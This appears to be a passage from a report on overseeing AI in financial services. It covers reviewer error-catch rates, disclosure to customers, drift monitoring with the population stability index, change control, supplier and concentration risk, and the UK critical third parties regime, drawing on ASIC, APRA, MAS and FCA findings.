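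AI can also check people's work. ASIC found that some firms were using or developing AI to identify signs of financial hardship that staff had missed in conversations with customers. Staff and the AI can each catch some of the other's errors, provided that staff keep listening for these signs themselves.

### Measuring how many errors people catch

ASIC did not test outcomes, so its review cannot show how many errors people caught. The 60% catch rate in the loan example is an assumption. A bank can measure its own catch rate by planting files with known errors among the ordinary ones and removing them before they affect anyone.

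If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 46% to 74%. With 200 planted errors and the same rate, the interval narrows to about 53% to 67%. The planted errors should resemble the AI's real ones, because reviewers will catch an income of $5 million on a shop assistant's application far more often than an income that is $5,000 too high. The bank should also spread the planted files over several months, because reviewers who know they are being tested that day will read more carefully.

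A bank could also run an experiment to compare two ways of working. For example, it could randomly assign reviewers to two groups and give them past files whose correct decisions it knows. The first group would see the AI's recommendation at once, and the second only after recording its own decision. Suppose each group reviews 100 files with wrong recommendations, and the first group catches 45 of the errors and the second 60. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 29 points. That would be reasonable evidence that reviewers catch fewer errors when they see the recommendation first, but weak evidence of how many fewer. The bank should also include files with correct recommendations, to see how often each group wrongly rejects them.

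A supervisor could ask for results like these instead of asking whether a model has a human in the loop. Firms would then have an incentive to plant easy errors, so the supervisor would need to see the files as well as the percentage of errors that reviewers caught.

### Telling customers about AI

Customers can sometimes catch errors that staff miss because they know their own income, health and history, but they need to know that something has gone wrong and, ideally, what part AI played. Only 10 of the 23 firms in ASIC's review had documented rules or principles about telling customers when they were dealing with AI or affected by it. Some of these rules or principles only prompted staff to consider whether to tell customers.

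One insurer used a supplier's AI to index the documents that customers sent with their claims, which included sensitive personal information. The AI helped staff find documents and did not decide claims. The insurer recognised that customers might be concerned about their documents being sent to another company for AI to read, but chose not to tell them specifically. It relied on its privacy policy, which said that it shared data with third parties, and on the data staying in Australia. It also did not tell customers whether they could opt out.

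The insurer could fairly argue that the AI did only administrative work. But it had identified a reason why customers might object, and a general statement about third parties would not alert them to it. The insurer could easily have disclosed this in a sentence on the claim form. ASIC used the case to illustrate how complex disclosure is and how a firm could lose customers' trust. It did not suggest that the insurer had broken the law.

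Firms asked ASIC how much AI had to be involved before they should disclose it, whether customers would find the information useful, and whether they needed to start disclosing models that had been in use for years. A model's age should not matter, since a refusal affects an applicant in the same way whether the model is old or new. The other two questions are harder, because customers will soon ignore the notice if it appears on every letter, even those where AI only checked the spelling. It would be more useful to tell customers when AI has influenced a decision about them or handled sensitive information, and what they can do about it.

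British firms have more specific duties. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explained that UK data protection law requires organisations to give people meaningful information about the logic and likely consequences of automated decisions. In a November 2026 statement on AI agents, the FCA warned firms to communicate transparently with consumers, as O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations*. The FCA's October guidance also covers vulnerable customers and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026).

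### Contesting a decision

No firm in ASIC's review appeared to have specific arrangements for contesting AI decisions, though some mentioned the idea in principle and some pointed to their ordinary complaints process. ASIC doubted that customers would often use that process to contest AI decisions, because they would not necessarily know that AI was involved.

The ordinary complaints process may be adequate if the person handling the complaint can find out the reasons for the decision. They would often need things that a complaints team doesn't normally have, such as the data that went into the model, the version in use on the day and someone who can explain the result. Without these, they may simply run the application through the same model and get the same answer. *FCA Approach to AI*, a summary by the law firm Herrington Carmichael, advises British firms to make sure that AI decisions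 are explainable and that customers have a way to contest them. The second depends on the first, because an applicant who doesn't know the reason for a refusal can't point out what is wrong with it.

Even a good process will correct only a small share of errors. Suppose that all 94 errors remaining in the loan example are wrongful refusals. If half of these applicants learn that they can contest the decision, a fifth of those do so, and the bank corrects 80% of the cases it reviews, then about nine people contest, seven or eight get a new decision, and at least 86 wrongful refusals remain. The process also will not reveal loans that the bank should have refused, because few applicants contest an approval.

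When an applicant successfully challenges an AI decision, the bank can look for other people affected by the same error. If one applicant shows that the AI ignored income from a second job, staff can search that month's refusals for other people with two jobs and reopen their cases. Those applicants then get a correction without having to know that AI was involved or that they had grounds to contest the refusal.

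## Monitoring AI after launch and controlling changes

An AI system that worked well at launch can get worse even if nobody changes it, so a bank shouldn't wait for customer complaints to reveal errors. Monitoring means regularly checking a system's inputs, outputs and results while it is in use. Change control means deciding who may alter the system, how much testing to repeat, and how to undo a change that goes wrong.

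### How a model drifts

*Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* distinguishes two main kinds of drift. Data drift is a change in the data. For example, customers' lifestyles may change, so that a model has to score people unlike those in its training data. Concept drift is a change in the relationship between the data and what the model predicts. For example, customers of the same age and income may start to prefer different products than before, so a model that recommends products will make worse suggestions.

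A bank can respond to data drift sooner than to concept drift. It can see data drift as soon as new applications arrive, and the model may still be right about each applicant. Concept drift makes the predictions wrong, and the bank may need months of new outcomes to measure it.

### Choosing what to measure

All the banks MAS reviewed in 2024 paid close attention to monitoring. They generally tracked the same things they had tested before launch, including stability, data quality and fairness. For a credit model, some of these can be measured much sooner than others.

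| Measure | When the bank can see it | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or impossible values | The same day | A data feed has broken |
| Mix of applicants and scores | Within weeks | Different people are applying, or the scores have shifted |
| Officers' reasons for overrides | Within weeks | The model misreads something in the files |
| Refusals, prices and abandoned applications in each group | Within weeks | Some customers are faring worse |
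| Missed first payments | A month or two after lending | Borrowers are riskier than their scores suggest |
| Defaults | Often a year or more after lending | The model's predictions were too optimistic |

ASIC found that most firms in its review monitored their models, but many focused on business measures and did not look more widely for harm to customers. A marketing model can beat its sales target by finding people who will buy a product that doesn't suit them. A credit model can keep losses at the planned level while wrongly refusing more people from one group, because refused applicants never appear in the loss figures. A firm has to measure such harm separately to notice it.

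### A drift index and its blind spots

The population stability index is a common measure of data drift. To use it, a bank sorts its customers into bands and compares each band's current share with its share when the bank validated the model:

index = Σ (actual − expected) × ln(actual / expected)

"Expected" is the share at validation, "actual" is the share now, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ sums the results for all the bands. No band's result can be negative, so growth in one band cannot cancel out a fall in another.

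Suppose that when a bank validated its model, 50% of its new borrowers were low risk, 30% medium and 20% high. The shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%.

| Risk band | Expected | Actual | Actual − expected | ln(actual / expected) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | 0.063 |

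Lenders usually treat an index below 0.1 as stable, so this result would not set off an alert, even though the high-risk group has grown by half. If 1% of low-risk, 4% of medium-risk and 12% of high-risk borrowers default, the bank should now expect 520 defaults for every 10,000 loans, up from 410. If high-risk borrowers kept replacing low-risk ones, they would have to reach about 33% of the total before the index passed 0.1.

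The 0.1 level is a rule of thumb that doesn't adjust for the number of customers counted. With 10,000 new borrowers in three bands, chance alone would push the index above 0.0006 in only about one month in twenty, so an index of 0.063 reflects a real change. But if a small lender sorted 100 new borrowers a month into ten equal bands, its index would average about 0.09 even if nothing had changed, and would pass 0.1 in roughly a third of months.

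The index can also stay at zero while a model fails. Suppose the mix of borrowers remains 50%, 30% and 20%, but a recession raises the default rate in the high-risk band from 12% to 18%. The bank should then expect 530 defaults per 10,000 loans, slightly more than in the first example.

For concept drift, MAS's paper mentions the characteristic stability index, which usually applies the same formula to a single input, such as income. It can help a bank identify which input has changed, but it doesn't measure who repaid, so the bank also has to compare predicted and actual defaults in each band.

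### Setting thresholds

Banks in Singapore usually set their monitoring thresholds while developing and validating a model, before anyone had a reason to argue that a bad result was acceptable. Some also added early warnings. In the example above, the bank could have asked an analyst to investigate if the high-risk share passed 25%, and would then have noticed the change that the index did not show.

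Thresholds can also be too strict, which causes too many false alarms. Suppose a bank tracks ten measures for each of 200 models every month, and each measure breaches its threshold by chance 5% of the time. The bank would get about 100 false alarms a month, and its staff would probably stop taking them seriously. If it acted only on breaches that lasted two months in a row, it would get about five, assuming that one month's chance result does not affect the next. But it would also respond to real faults a month later. That delay may be acceptable for a model that forecasts cash withdrawals, but not for one that blocks customers' payments.

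A threshold also needs a named person who must act when it is crossed. APRA expects boards to oversee an AI strategy with clearly defined triggers, so that the firm acts in time when AI does not work as expected.

### Finding the cause of a breach

Most of the banks in Singapore had a process for tracking problems from discovery to resolution and reporting serious ones to more senior staff. It makes sense to start an investigation with causes that are quick to check, such as a broken data feed, a software release or a supplier's update. The cause matters because the wrong remedy can make things worse. For example, retraining a model on data from a broken feed builds the fault into the new version.

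ASIC found that some firms looked for the root cause of unexpected results and tested whether customers had suffered. A poorer response was simply to change a model's thresholds until its outputs were back within the firm's appetite for business risk.

Suppose a bank normally approves 6,000 of 10,000 loan applications. A software fault then starts counting transfers between a customer's own accounts as income. This raises the scores of 2,000 applicants who often make such transfers, and approvals rise to 6,600. Without looking for the cause, the bank raises its minimum score until approvals return to 6,000.

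| | Model working properly | With the fault | After raising the minimum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, unaffected by the fault | 4,800 | 4,800 | 4,300 |
| Approved, with inflated income | 1,200 | 1,800 | 1,700 |
| Total approved | 6,000 | 6,600 | 6,000 |
| Decisions that differ from the working model's | 0 | 600 | 1,000 |

The approval rate is back to normal, but the bank now makes more wrong decisions than it did before it acted. It refuses 500 people it should have approved and lends to 500 it should have refused. A monthly report that showed only the approval rate would make the problem look solved.

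### Licensee A and Licensee B

ASIC described two firms, which it called Licensee A and Licensee B, that used AI models to predict which consumers would default. The supplier of the platform that ran Licensee A's model recalibrated the scores, which changed how they related to risk. Licensee A noted that "time did not allow for thorough testing" and that it had created no documents to establish the effect of the change.

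Recalibration can change who gets a loan even if the lender's own rules stay the same. If a score of 600 used to mean a 5% chance of default and now means 8%, a lender that keeps 600 as its minimum will accept riskier borrowers. Licensee A could have scored a few thousand past applicants with the old and new versions and counted how many decisions changed. If it had no time to run this test first, it could have sent borderline cases to staff until it did.

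Licensee B noticed unexpected scores from its model during routine weekly monitoring. It looked for the root cause so that it could fix the problem, then investigated whether any consumers had been affected and found that none had.

Licensee A's customers may also have suffered no harm, since ASIC reported none, but the firm had no good way of knowing. Licensee B could support its answer with evidence, and its weekly checks also limited how long a fault could continue. If a fault causes 20 wrong refusals a week, a firm has about 20 cases to correct if it finds the fault within a week, and more than 1,000 if it finds it after a year.

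To check for harm, a firm needs to know when the fault began and which decisions it could have affected. It can then rerun those cases with the correct data or an earlier version of the model and contact the customers whose results change. This is possible only if the firm has kept each decision along with the data and model version behind it.

### Occasional checks and continuous monitoring

A few firms in ASIC's review, all at an early stage of using AI, reported testing their models only before and during launch. After that, they reviewed a model only when some event triggered a review. This works for obvious failures, but a model that slowly becomes less accurate may never cause such an event. ASIC considered it better practice to review a model's data and outputs regularly.

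In late 2025, APRA found that large Australian institutions still relied on checks of sample cases at a single point in time. Few had continuous validation or monitoring that would promptly detect drift, bias or failing controls. APRA considered occasional checks unsuitable for models that can learn, adapt and degrade. Many credit models do not learn between retrainings, but they still degrade as customers and the economy change.

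Sampling rarely is a bigger problem than sampling itself. Suppose a fault affects 2% of a bank's decisions. A reviewer who checks 25 random files once a year has about a 60% chance of seeing no faulty ones. If the reviewer checks 25 every week, that chance falls to about 2% after eight weeks. Even a very large annual sample would miss a fault that began the next day.

APRA expects monitoring to be "continuous and proportionate to the criticality of the use case", so a bank might check a fraud model hourly and a model that sorts internal emails once a quarter. Weak monitoring is probably not limited to Australia, since only about half of the firms that answered the full British survey in 2026 reported ongoing monitoring.

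### Changing a model and undoing the change

Once a bank knows why a model has got worse, it may need to change the model. Most of the banks that MAS reviewed required their control functions to approve significant changes before the new version went live. The bank has to define in advance what counts as significant, or the team that wants the change will decide. Switching to a new type of model is clearly significant. Raising a minimum score from 600 to 620 could affect more applicants than a full retraining, even though it may look minor.

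A bank needs records of the training data, settings and trained model, as well as the program code, to return safely to an earlier version of an AI system. Suppose a bank restores last month's credit model but leaves this month's data preparation in place. If the new preparation records monthly income and the old model expects annual figures, the model will treat applicants as earning about a twelfth of their actual income. Banks also kept version records for suppliers' AI, although a supplier may not announce a change it considers immaterial.

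APRA found that the volume and speed of AI-assisted software development strained firms' controls over changes and releases. If developers produce three times as many changes and the same people approve them, those people have a third as much time for each change. Firms can automate routine tests to save reviewers time, but someone still has to notice when, for example, a small change to a data feed will alter a credit model's inputs.

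### Models that update automatically

Some models need frequent changes because people are trying to defeat them. Fraudsters change their methods to avoid detection, so a fraud model may go out of date much faster than a system that summarises customers' calls. Some banks in Singapore therefore let such models update automatically, and some called them "dynamic AI".

These banks required a justification for automatic updating and defined what could change without approval. For example, a system might retrain the model on recent data but not alter its basic design or the settings that control training. The banks also added checks on the quality of incoming data and used stricter alert thresholds. These controls are sensible because no person approves each new version before it affects customers.

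Automatic updates can hide slow drift if the bank also updates its point of comparison. Suppose that, in four equal steps, the high-risk share of a bank's customers rises from 20% to 40% and the low-risk share falls from 50% to 30%. If the bank resets the expected shares after every step, the population stability index never exceeds 0.02. Compared with the original shares, the index is 0.24, well above the usual alert level. The bank should keep the original comparison alongside the latest one. It can also test each new version on the same set of old cases, to check that a model that has improved at catching new frauds still catches old ones.

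### Fallback plans and kill switches

A bank sometimes has to stop using a model before a repaired version is ready. The banks in MAS's review generally had contingency plans for AI, especially for critical functions, although these plans often covered technology in general. The plans typically named an alternative system or a manual process, and the banks reviewed and tested the plans regularly. MAS noted that a general plan may need additions for AI, such as a level of performance at which staff must switch to the backup.

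A manual fallback may be much less useful than a bank's plan suggests. If AI helps a bank decide 10,000 loan applications a month and a person needs 30 minutes to decide each one manually, the bank would need 5,000 hours of work a month, or about 36 people working 140 hours each. A bank that has kept only four loan officers could handle 1,120 applications a month, so its plan would have to specify which customers come first and what to tell the others. A simpler model that the bank has already approved could handle the full volume, but if it uses the same data feed as the main model, a fault in the feed will disable both.

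A few banks also had kill switches to deactivate mission-critical AI, such as AI used in trading, if it exceeded the bank's risk tolerance. Switching off a system can also cause harm. Stopping a trading program may leave the bank with large positions that nobody is managing, and payments may go unchecked when a fraud model stops. The bank therefore has to decide beforehand what happens to unfinished work and who takes over. It also has to give someone the authority to use the switch at night or during a market panic, when senior managers may be hard to reach.

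### Retiring a model

APRA found weak controls over monitoring, changes and retirement. It did not describe particular failures, but one could occur if a bank turned off a credit model and left its last scores in a database. If the collections team's software continued to read those scores, the team would still be deciding whom to call a year later based on customers' old circumstances. The bank would receive no alert because it would have stopped monitoring the model when it turned it off.

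To prevent this, staff can block access to the old scores, preferably in a test environment first, and see which systems stop working. The bank should also keep a copy of the model and the records of its decisions for as long as customers can complain about those decisions. If the retired model remains as a backup, it still needs an owner and regular tests.

### Monitoring generative AI

Drift measures suit scoring models because each score is a number, so a bank can count the customers in each band. They are much less useful for a system that drafts replies to complaints, because a complaint often has no single correct reply. A bank could measure the length of the replies or count certain words, but a reply that quotes the wrong interest rate might look normal on both measures. The supplier may also change the underlying model, which can alter the replies even when customers ask the same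 questions.

In mid-2024, the more advanced banks in Singapore built test sets for their own uses of generative AI, which they could use to monitor a system after launch and to compare it with newer models. Suppose a bank has 200 customer questions with expert-approved answers. Its system answers 184 correctly before a supplier's update and 172 afterwards. Sixteen answers went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. If the update had made no real difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time, so the bank has good reason to investigate.

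Customers may start asking about a new product or a recent scandal that the test set does not cover, so the bank also needs people to judge a random sample of real replies. Human feedback played a key part in monitoring at the banks that MAS reviewed. However, a customer's thumbs-up is weak evidence that an answer is correct, because customers often can't tell.

Most of those banks also filtered the inputs and outputs of generative AI. The filters could remove personal details, reject abusive requests, or send a doubtful output to a person or another AI model for review. The number of outputs blocked each week is a useful measure because a sudden rise may mean that users or the model have changed. A filter for abusive language will not catch a polite but false answer. AI reviewers can check far more text than people can, but they may make the same mistakes as the first model, and their supplier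 may update them. A bank that uses an AI reviewer should keep comparing the reviewer's judgements with those of experts.

Recent advice to firms puts more emphasis on records. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers in the United States, covered generative AI in its annual report of December 2025. According to a summary by the law firm Debevoise, *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA suggested that firms review prompts and responses over time, keep logs of them and track which version of a model they used. Another law firm, Goodwin (2026), listed human checks of outputs among FINRA's examples. A broker that receives a complaint about a wrong answer can use these records to find out whether similar answers began on the day of a supplier's update. The logs may contain customers' personal information, so the broker has to limit who can read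 them and how long it keeps them.

*Model Risk Management for LLMs* (2025) proposes that banks include large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in their ordinary model risk management. It recommends monitoring outputs for validity, bias, toxicity and breaches of privacy. It also adapts the term "data drift" to mean a change in the prompts that users write. A bank could sort prompts by subject and use the population stability index to detect changes in what customers ask about, but this would not show whether the answers were right.

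Industry groups have also produced practical material, including the March 2026 toolkit that contains MAS's industry handbook and covers traditional AI, generative AI and agents, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026). There is much less public evidence of what firms do. FINRA's list consists of suggestions, the proposal for language models does not show that any bank has adopted it, and MAS made its observations when banks mostly kept generative AI away from customers. Supervisors could learn more by asking each firm what problem its monitoring last found in a generative system, how long it had lasted and how many customers it had affected.

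## Overseeing AI bought from suppliers

Monitoring and change control are harder when another company owns the model. The firm can see the model's inputs and outputs, but the supplier decides how it works, when it changes and how much to disclose. The firm is still responsible for the results. ASIC expects licensees to choose suitable suppliers, monitor their performance and deal with any problems they cause. According to *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI*, a note by the law firm Foot Anstey, the FCA likewise holds British firms responsible for the effects of third-party AI products.

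A third party is an outside company that supplies AI to a firm, and a fourth party is a supplier to that supplier. Suppose a bank buys a tool that drafts replies to complaints. The software company that sells the tool may rent a language model from a developer, which may run the model on a cloud provider's computers. The bank has a contract only with the software company, but the tool stops working if any of the three companies fails.

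### How much AI firms buy

In ASIC's review, third parties had developed the models in 30% of the use cases, or about 187 of 624. Thirteen of the 23 firms bought at least half of their models, and four bought all of them. The firms that relied most on suppliers probably had few use cases, since the overall share was only 30%. ASIC noted that buying AI particularly helps smaller firms, which often lack the money and technical staff to build it. The same shortages make it harder for them to check what they have bought.

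The British survey of July 2026 found that firms relied more on suppliers for AI than in earlier surveys. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reported that third parties provided 39% of all AI systems, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. Among systems that firms rated as highly material, the share was 53%, up from 35% in 2024. Changes in which firms replied may explain part of these increases.

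Firms rated about 7% of their systems as highly material. For every 1,000 systems, about 390 came from third parties and 70 were highly material, including 37 from third parties. So 9.5% of third-party systems were highly material, compared with 5.4% of those that firms built themselves. Ten firms reported 43% of all the systems, so their habits heavily influence these percentages.

### What a firm needs to learn

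In the same survey, 77% of firms reported deep knowledge of the AI they had built, more than three times the share that reported it for suppliers' AI. Wraight also reported that 81% relied on contracts and on suppliers' assurances, which can include certificates and test reports. The governance difficulty firms named most often was applying model risk management to suppliers' models (54%). Drawing on its contact with firms during 2025, the FCA also called it a "challenge" for them to assess whether AI run by suppliers fits their own risk frameworks, according to MLex.

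A buyer can oversee a model without seeing its code, but it needs some facts about the model and a plan for when the supplier withholds them.

| What the firm needs to know | Why it matters | What the firm can do without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model works badly | Staff learn which results to distrust | Test it on past cases, group by group |
| What data trained it | The firm's customers may differ from the people in the data | Compare error rates between groups |
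| Which version is running | Results can shift overnight | Rerun a fixed set of cases and look for changes |
| What happens to customers' data | The supplier may store it abroad or train models on it | Remove identifying details, or send nothing |
| Which fourth parties the supplier uses | A backup may depend on the same company | Keep a fallback that needs no outside AI |

ASIC described one firm that got most of its models from third parties and could not identify the AI technique behind all of them. The firm told ASIC that suppliers were "hesitant to provide details beyond standard marketing literature" because of intellectual property concerns. The firm described how it judged whether a bought model was accurate and suitable, but produced no policy on suppliers and no documented process for validating, monitoring or reviewing their models. The suppliers' secrecy may explain why the firm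 did not know the techniques, but the firm could have documented a process without their help.

Another firm applied the same principles to bought models as to its own. It required proof of independent validation from the supplier and did its own validation before using a model. It set service levels, including backups and disaster recovery plans. It had a process for learning of model changes, obtaining the supplier's monitoring results and considering fourth-party risks. ASIC did not report whether this firm's models performed better, but the firm was much better placed to assess their performance.

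### Why suppliers withhold detail

Both firms and suppliers usually cite intellectual property as the reason. ITFA (2025), a trade finance association, warned that the gap in knowledge between suppliers and financial institutions was widening as technology became more complex, and that intellectual property and an opaque supplier market were making it worse.

A supplier has good reason to protect its code and training details, which a competitor could copy, and a fraud-detection company also has to keep its rules from fraudsters. These reasons are much weaker for a version number, a list of known weaknesses or a table of error rates by age group. A supplier that refuses to disclose even these may never have run the relevant tests, or it may rent the model from a developer that has told it very little. A firm should ask why the supplier is refusing, because a confidentiality agreement helps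 only if the supplier has the information.

### Testing a model from the outside

A firm can learn a lot from a model's outputs alone. Suppose a supplier claims that its AI reads payslips with 95% accuracy. A bank tries it on 200 of its own payslips, and it reads 176 correctly, or 88%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 92%, so the claim does not hold for this bank. The supplier may have been honest but tested the AI on tidier documents.

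The firm's past cases are especially useful for testing a supplier's model because the firm knows how they turned out. A lender can use old applications to test the model for accuracy and bias, and can vary the inputs, just as it would with its own model. If raising only an applicant's income lowers the score, the lender can ask the supplier why. Old cases are a fair test only if the supplier did not train the model on them, which it may have done if the lender once shared its records.

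A fixed set of cases can also reveal changes that the supplier does not announce. Most credit models give the same application the same score every time, so if a lender resubmits the same 300 old applications each night, a single different score shows that something has changed. If an update altered 1% of scores at random, the check would miss it only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). It would be more likely to miss an update that affected only a kind of applicant missing from the set. The check is less precise for generative AI, whose wording can vary between runs, so staff have to compare the number of correct answers instead.

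Outside tests can't establish what the supplier does with customers' data, how well it protects its systems or whether it will be in business next year. A firm depends on documents, inspections and the contract for those.

### The contract terms that matter

APRA found that contracts often lagged behind how firms were using suppliers' AI. It saw little evidence of specific terms on audit rights, model updates, incident notification or changes to data handling.

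An audit right lets the firm, or someone it appoints, inspect the supplier's records and controls. A supplier with thousands of customers may offer a report from an independent auditor instead, to avoid a separate inspection for each customer. That can be adequate for security, where most customers want to know the same things. But a security report will not show a lender which applicants the model wrongly refuses, so the lender also needs evidence from validation.

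Contract terms on model changes often cover only "material" changes. If the supplier decides what is material, it may not mention a small recalibration that moves 300 of one bank's applicants below the minimum score. The contract could instead require notice of any update that changes more than, say, 0.5% of results on an agreed set of cases. The notice should give the firm time to finish its own tests, and the firm should be able to keep the old version until then. Such a term could have helped Licensee A, the lender that had no time to test its supplier's recalibration. Urgent security fixes need an exception, but the firm should test them straight afterwards.

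**Incident reports.** The contract should require the supplier to report wrong results as well as outages and break-ins, because the supplier may not think of wrong results as incidents. If one lender discovers that a supplier's model misreads overtime pay, the supplier's other customers need to know, but they are unlikely to hear it from the lender, which may be a competitor. The supplier should report when the fault began and which versions of the model had it, so each firm can find the decisions it needs to rerun.

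Data terms should specify where the supplier keeps customers' information, for how long, and whether it may use the information to train models. They should also bind fourth parties (the supplier's own suppliers), because a software company's promise to delete medical reports does little to protect customers if the developer it relies on keeps copies. APRA looked for terms on changes to data handling, which matter because a supplier that has only stored documents may later want to train models on them.

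Exit terms cover what happens when the firm's relationship with a supplier ends. The firm needs its data back in a usable format, proof that the supplier has deleted its copies, and continued service while it moves to a replacement. It also needs the records behind past decisions, in case customers complain.

A small firm can rarely dictate such terms to a large technology company, but it can limit what it uses the product for. A lender that can't get notice of model changes might use the product to sort documents but not to score applicants. Compensation clauses are a poor substitute for such limits. If a contract caps the supplier's liability at $200,000 and a faulty update leads to 100 extra defaults costing $5,000 each, the lender loses $300,000 even if the supplier pays the full $200,000. The customers who took on loans they could not afford may receive no compensation.

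### Depending on one supplier

APRA found that some of the institutions it studied in late 2025 relied heavily on one provider for several uses of AI. This can be sensible, because the firm negotiates one contract, reviews one company's security and trains its staff on one system. But backup plans that work for each use separately may not work together. For example, a bank might plan to have the same 20 experienced staff take over if its fraud model, claims tool or complaints assistant fails. If all three use the same supplier's model and that model fails, the bank may need 60 people at once.

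Few of the institutions had shown robust contingency plans or tested how they would leave or replace a critical AI provider. A test can check whether a firm could replace a provider before its contract ended. If a supplier can end a contract with three months' notice, but a bank needs six months to replace it (two to choose a replacement, one to connect it and three to validate it), the bank would have no approved model for three months. To avoid this gap, the bank could negotiate a longer notice period, validate a second supplier's model in advance or keep a simpler model of its own.

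The replacement may also behave differently. Its scores may use a different scale, and instructions written for one language model may work badly with another. A bank can test this by running a few hundred past cases through the replacement and counting how many decisions change. Without such a test, the bank has little evidence that its written exit plan would work.

APRA expects firms to map the whole AI supply chain, including material fourth parties (their suppliers' own suppliers), and to consider whether they could realistically replace a critical provider. It also found that when AI comes embedded in other software, it can be hard to see the foundation models (large general-purpose models on which other companies build products), sources of training data and fourth parties behind it. A bank might therefore buy a backup from a different software company without learning that both products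 use the same developer's model.

### One fault at many firms

The same hidden overlap can exist across an industry. Suppose 20 banks buy complaint tools from five software companies, with four banks choosing each company. If four of the five companies rent the same developer's model, 16 of the 20 banks depend on that developer, even though the market looks competitive. No bank can see this from its own contracts, because it doesn't know which companies the other banks buy from or, in many cases, whose model its own supplier rents.

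A shared supplier can also make a widespread failure much more likely without changing any one bank's own risk. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If 20 banks each use a different supplier, and the suppliers fail independently, the chance that five or more banks are affected that year is about 0.3%. If all 20 use the same supplier, there is a 5% chance that a failure affects all of them at once. In both cases, each bank would correctly record a 5% risk, and an average of one bank a year would be affected.

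A faulty update is harder to notice than a complete outage because the model may keep producing plausible answers. 凤凰网 gave the example of an update that makes several institutions' trading systems miscalculate risk at the same time. Shared errors are also worse for customers than independent ones. If three lenders' models each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants and their mistakes are independent, only one good applicant in 1,000 is refused by all three. That could rise to one in ten if the lenders share a model.

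Surveys can show some of the supplier concentration that individual firms can't see. In July 2026 the three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that British firms reported, according to DIGIT. Each relationship counts equally, so a small trial counts as much as a system that handles every payment. In the 2024 survey, the Bank of England and the FCA found that the top three accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers.

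Of the financial firms that responded to the Cambridge survey, which ended in January 2026, 76% used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Many firms used several developers, which may make it easier to switch. But a firm that uses one developer for customer service and another for software could still have no tested replacement for either.

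In the 2026 survey, 40% of British firms rated dependence on critical third parties as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected it to be one within three years. A cloud outage in October 2025 had already affected numerous financial firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. UK Finance, a banking trade body, warned in *Frontier AI implications financial stability* that a provider's precautionary shutdown of a shared service could also disrupt many firms at once. It added that the Bank of England was considering AI scenarios for its cyber and operational tests, with an emphasis on simultaneous failures at several firms.

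### The UK regime for critical third parties

The United Kingdom has given its financial regulators direct powers over some suppliers. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, had monitored reliance on outside suppliers since 2017. In 2021 it concluded that growing reliance on a few suppliers could threaten financial stability unless regulators oversaw them more directly (HM Treasury, 2024). Parliament created the powers in 2023, and the regulators' rules took effect in January 2025. The rules apply to a supplier only after the Treasury designates it as a critical third party, meaning one whose failure could hit many financial firms at once.

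The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the British or European businesses of four cloud providers: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The nine include no company whose main business is developing AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell AI through their clouds, but the regulators oversee only the systemic services they provide to the financial sector. The government's announcement of the first four, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, did not specify whether those services include AI models.

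Designated providers must follow six fundamental rules, similar to the high-level principles for regulated financial firms, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*. The regulators can also require providers to test how they would cope with severe disruption, assess themselves and undergo reviews by outside experts. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* adds that providers may have to report incidents in stages to the regulators and the affected firms. A small bank could therefore receive incident reports that it would have struggled to negotiate.

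The regime is meant to keep services running, so a cloud provider could satisfy every rule while a model on its computers wrongly refused thousands of applicants. Designation also doesn't replace a bank's own tests or exit plan.

There is still disagreement over whether to designate AI developers as well. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended designating AI and cloud providers that are critical to finance. The committee welcomed the July designations but noted that the government might need to add specific AI firms as use expands, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). The committee had also accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach to AI. Breeden (2026) rejected that criticism on behalf of the Bank of England in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*.

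The government expects the number of designations to stay small, and wide use of a developer's models does not by itself make the developer critical. For example, if 10% of firms used a model to screen payments and had no working replacement, its failure could stop people from being paid. That would be more serious than the failure of a model that 76% of firms used to summarise meetings. To tell such cases apart, the Treasury would need to know which important services depend on each developer, including through fourth parties, and how long each firm could manage without it. Judging by the gaps that APRA found in Australia, many firms could not yet supply that information.

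## Boards, risk functions and internal audit

A bank can know that a critical supplier has no tested replacement, or that a model has drifted, and still do nothing. Someone senior has to decide whether to accept the risk, pay to reduce it or stop using the AI. In a large firm, this work involves the board, a named executive, risk staff and internal auditors.

### Who does what

Suppose an insurer wants AI to settle small claims without staff involvement. The board sets the limits but doesn't review the model's design. It might let the AI settle claims of up to $2,000, and require managers to hand the work back to staff if the AI wrongly refuses more than 2% of valid claims. Directors should also ask how managers will count wrong refusals, since many customers never complain.

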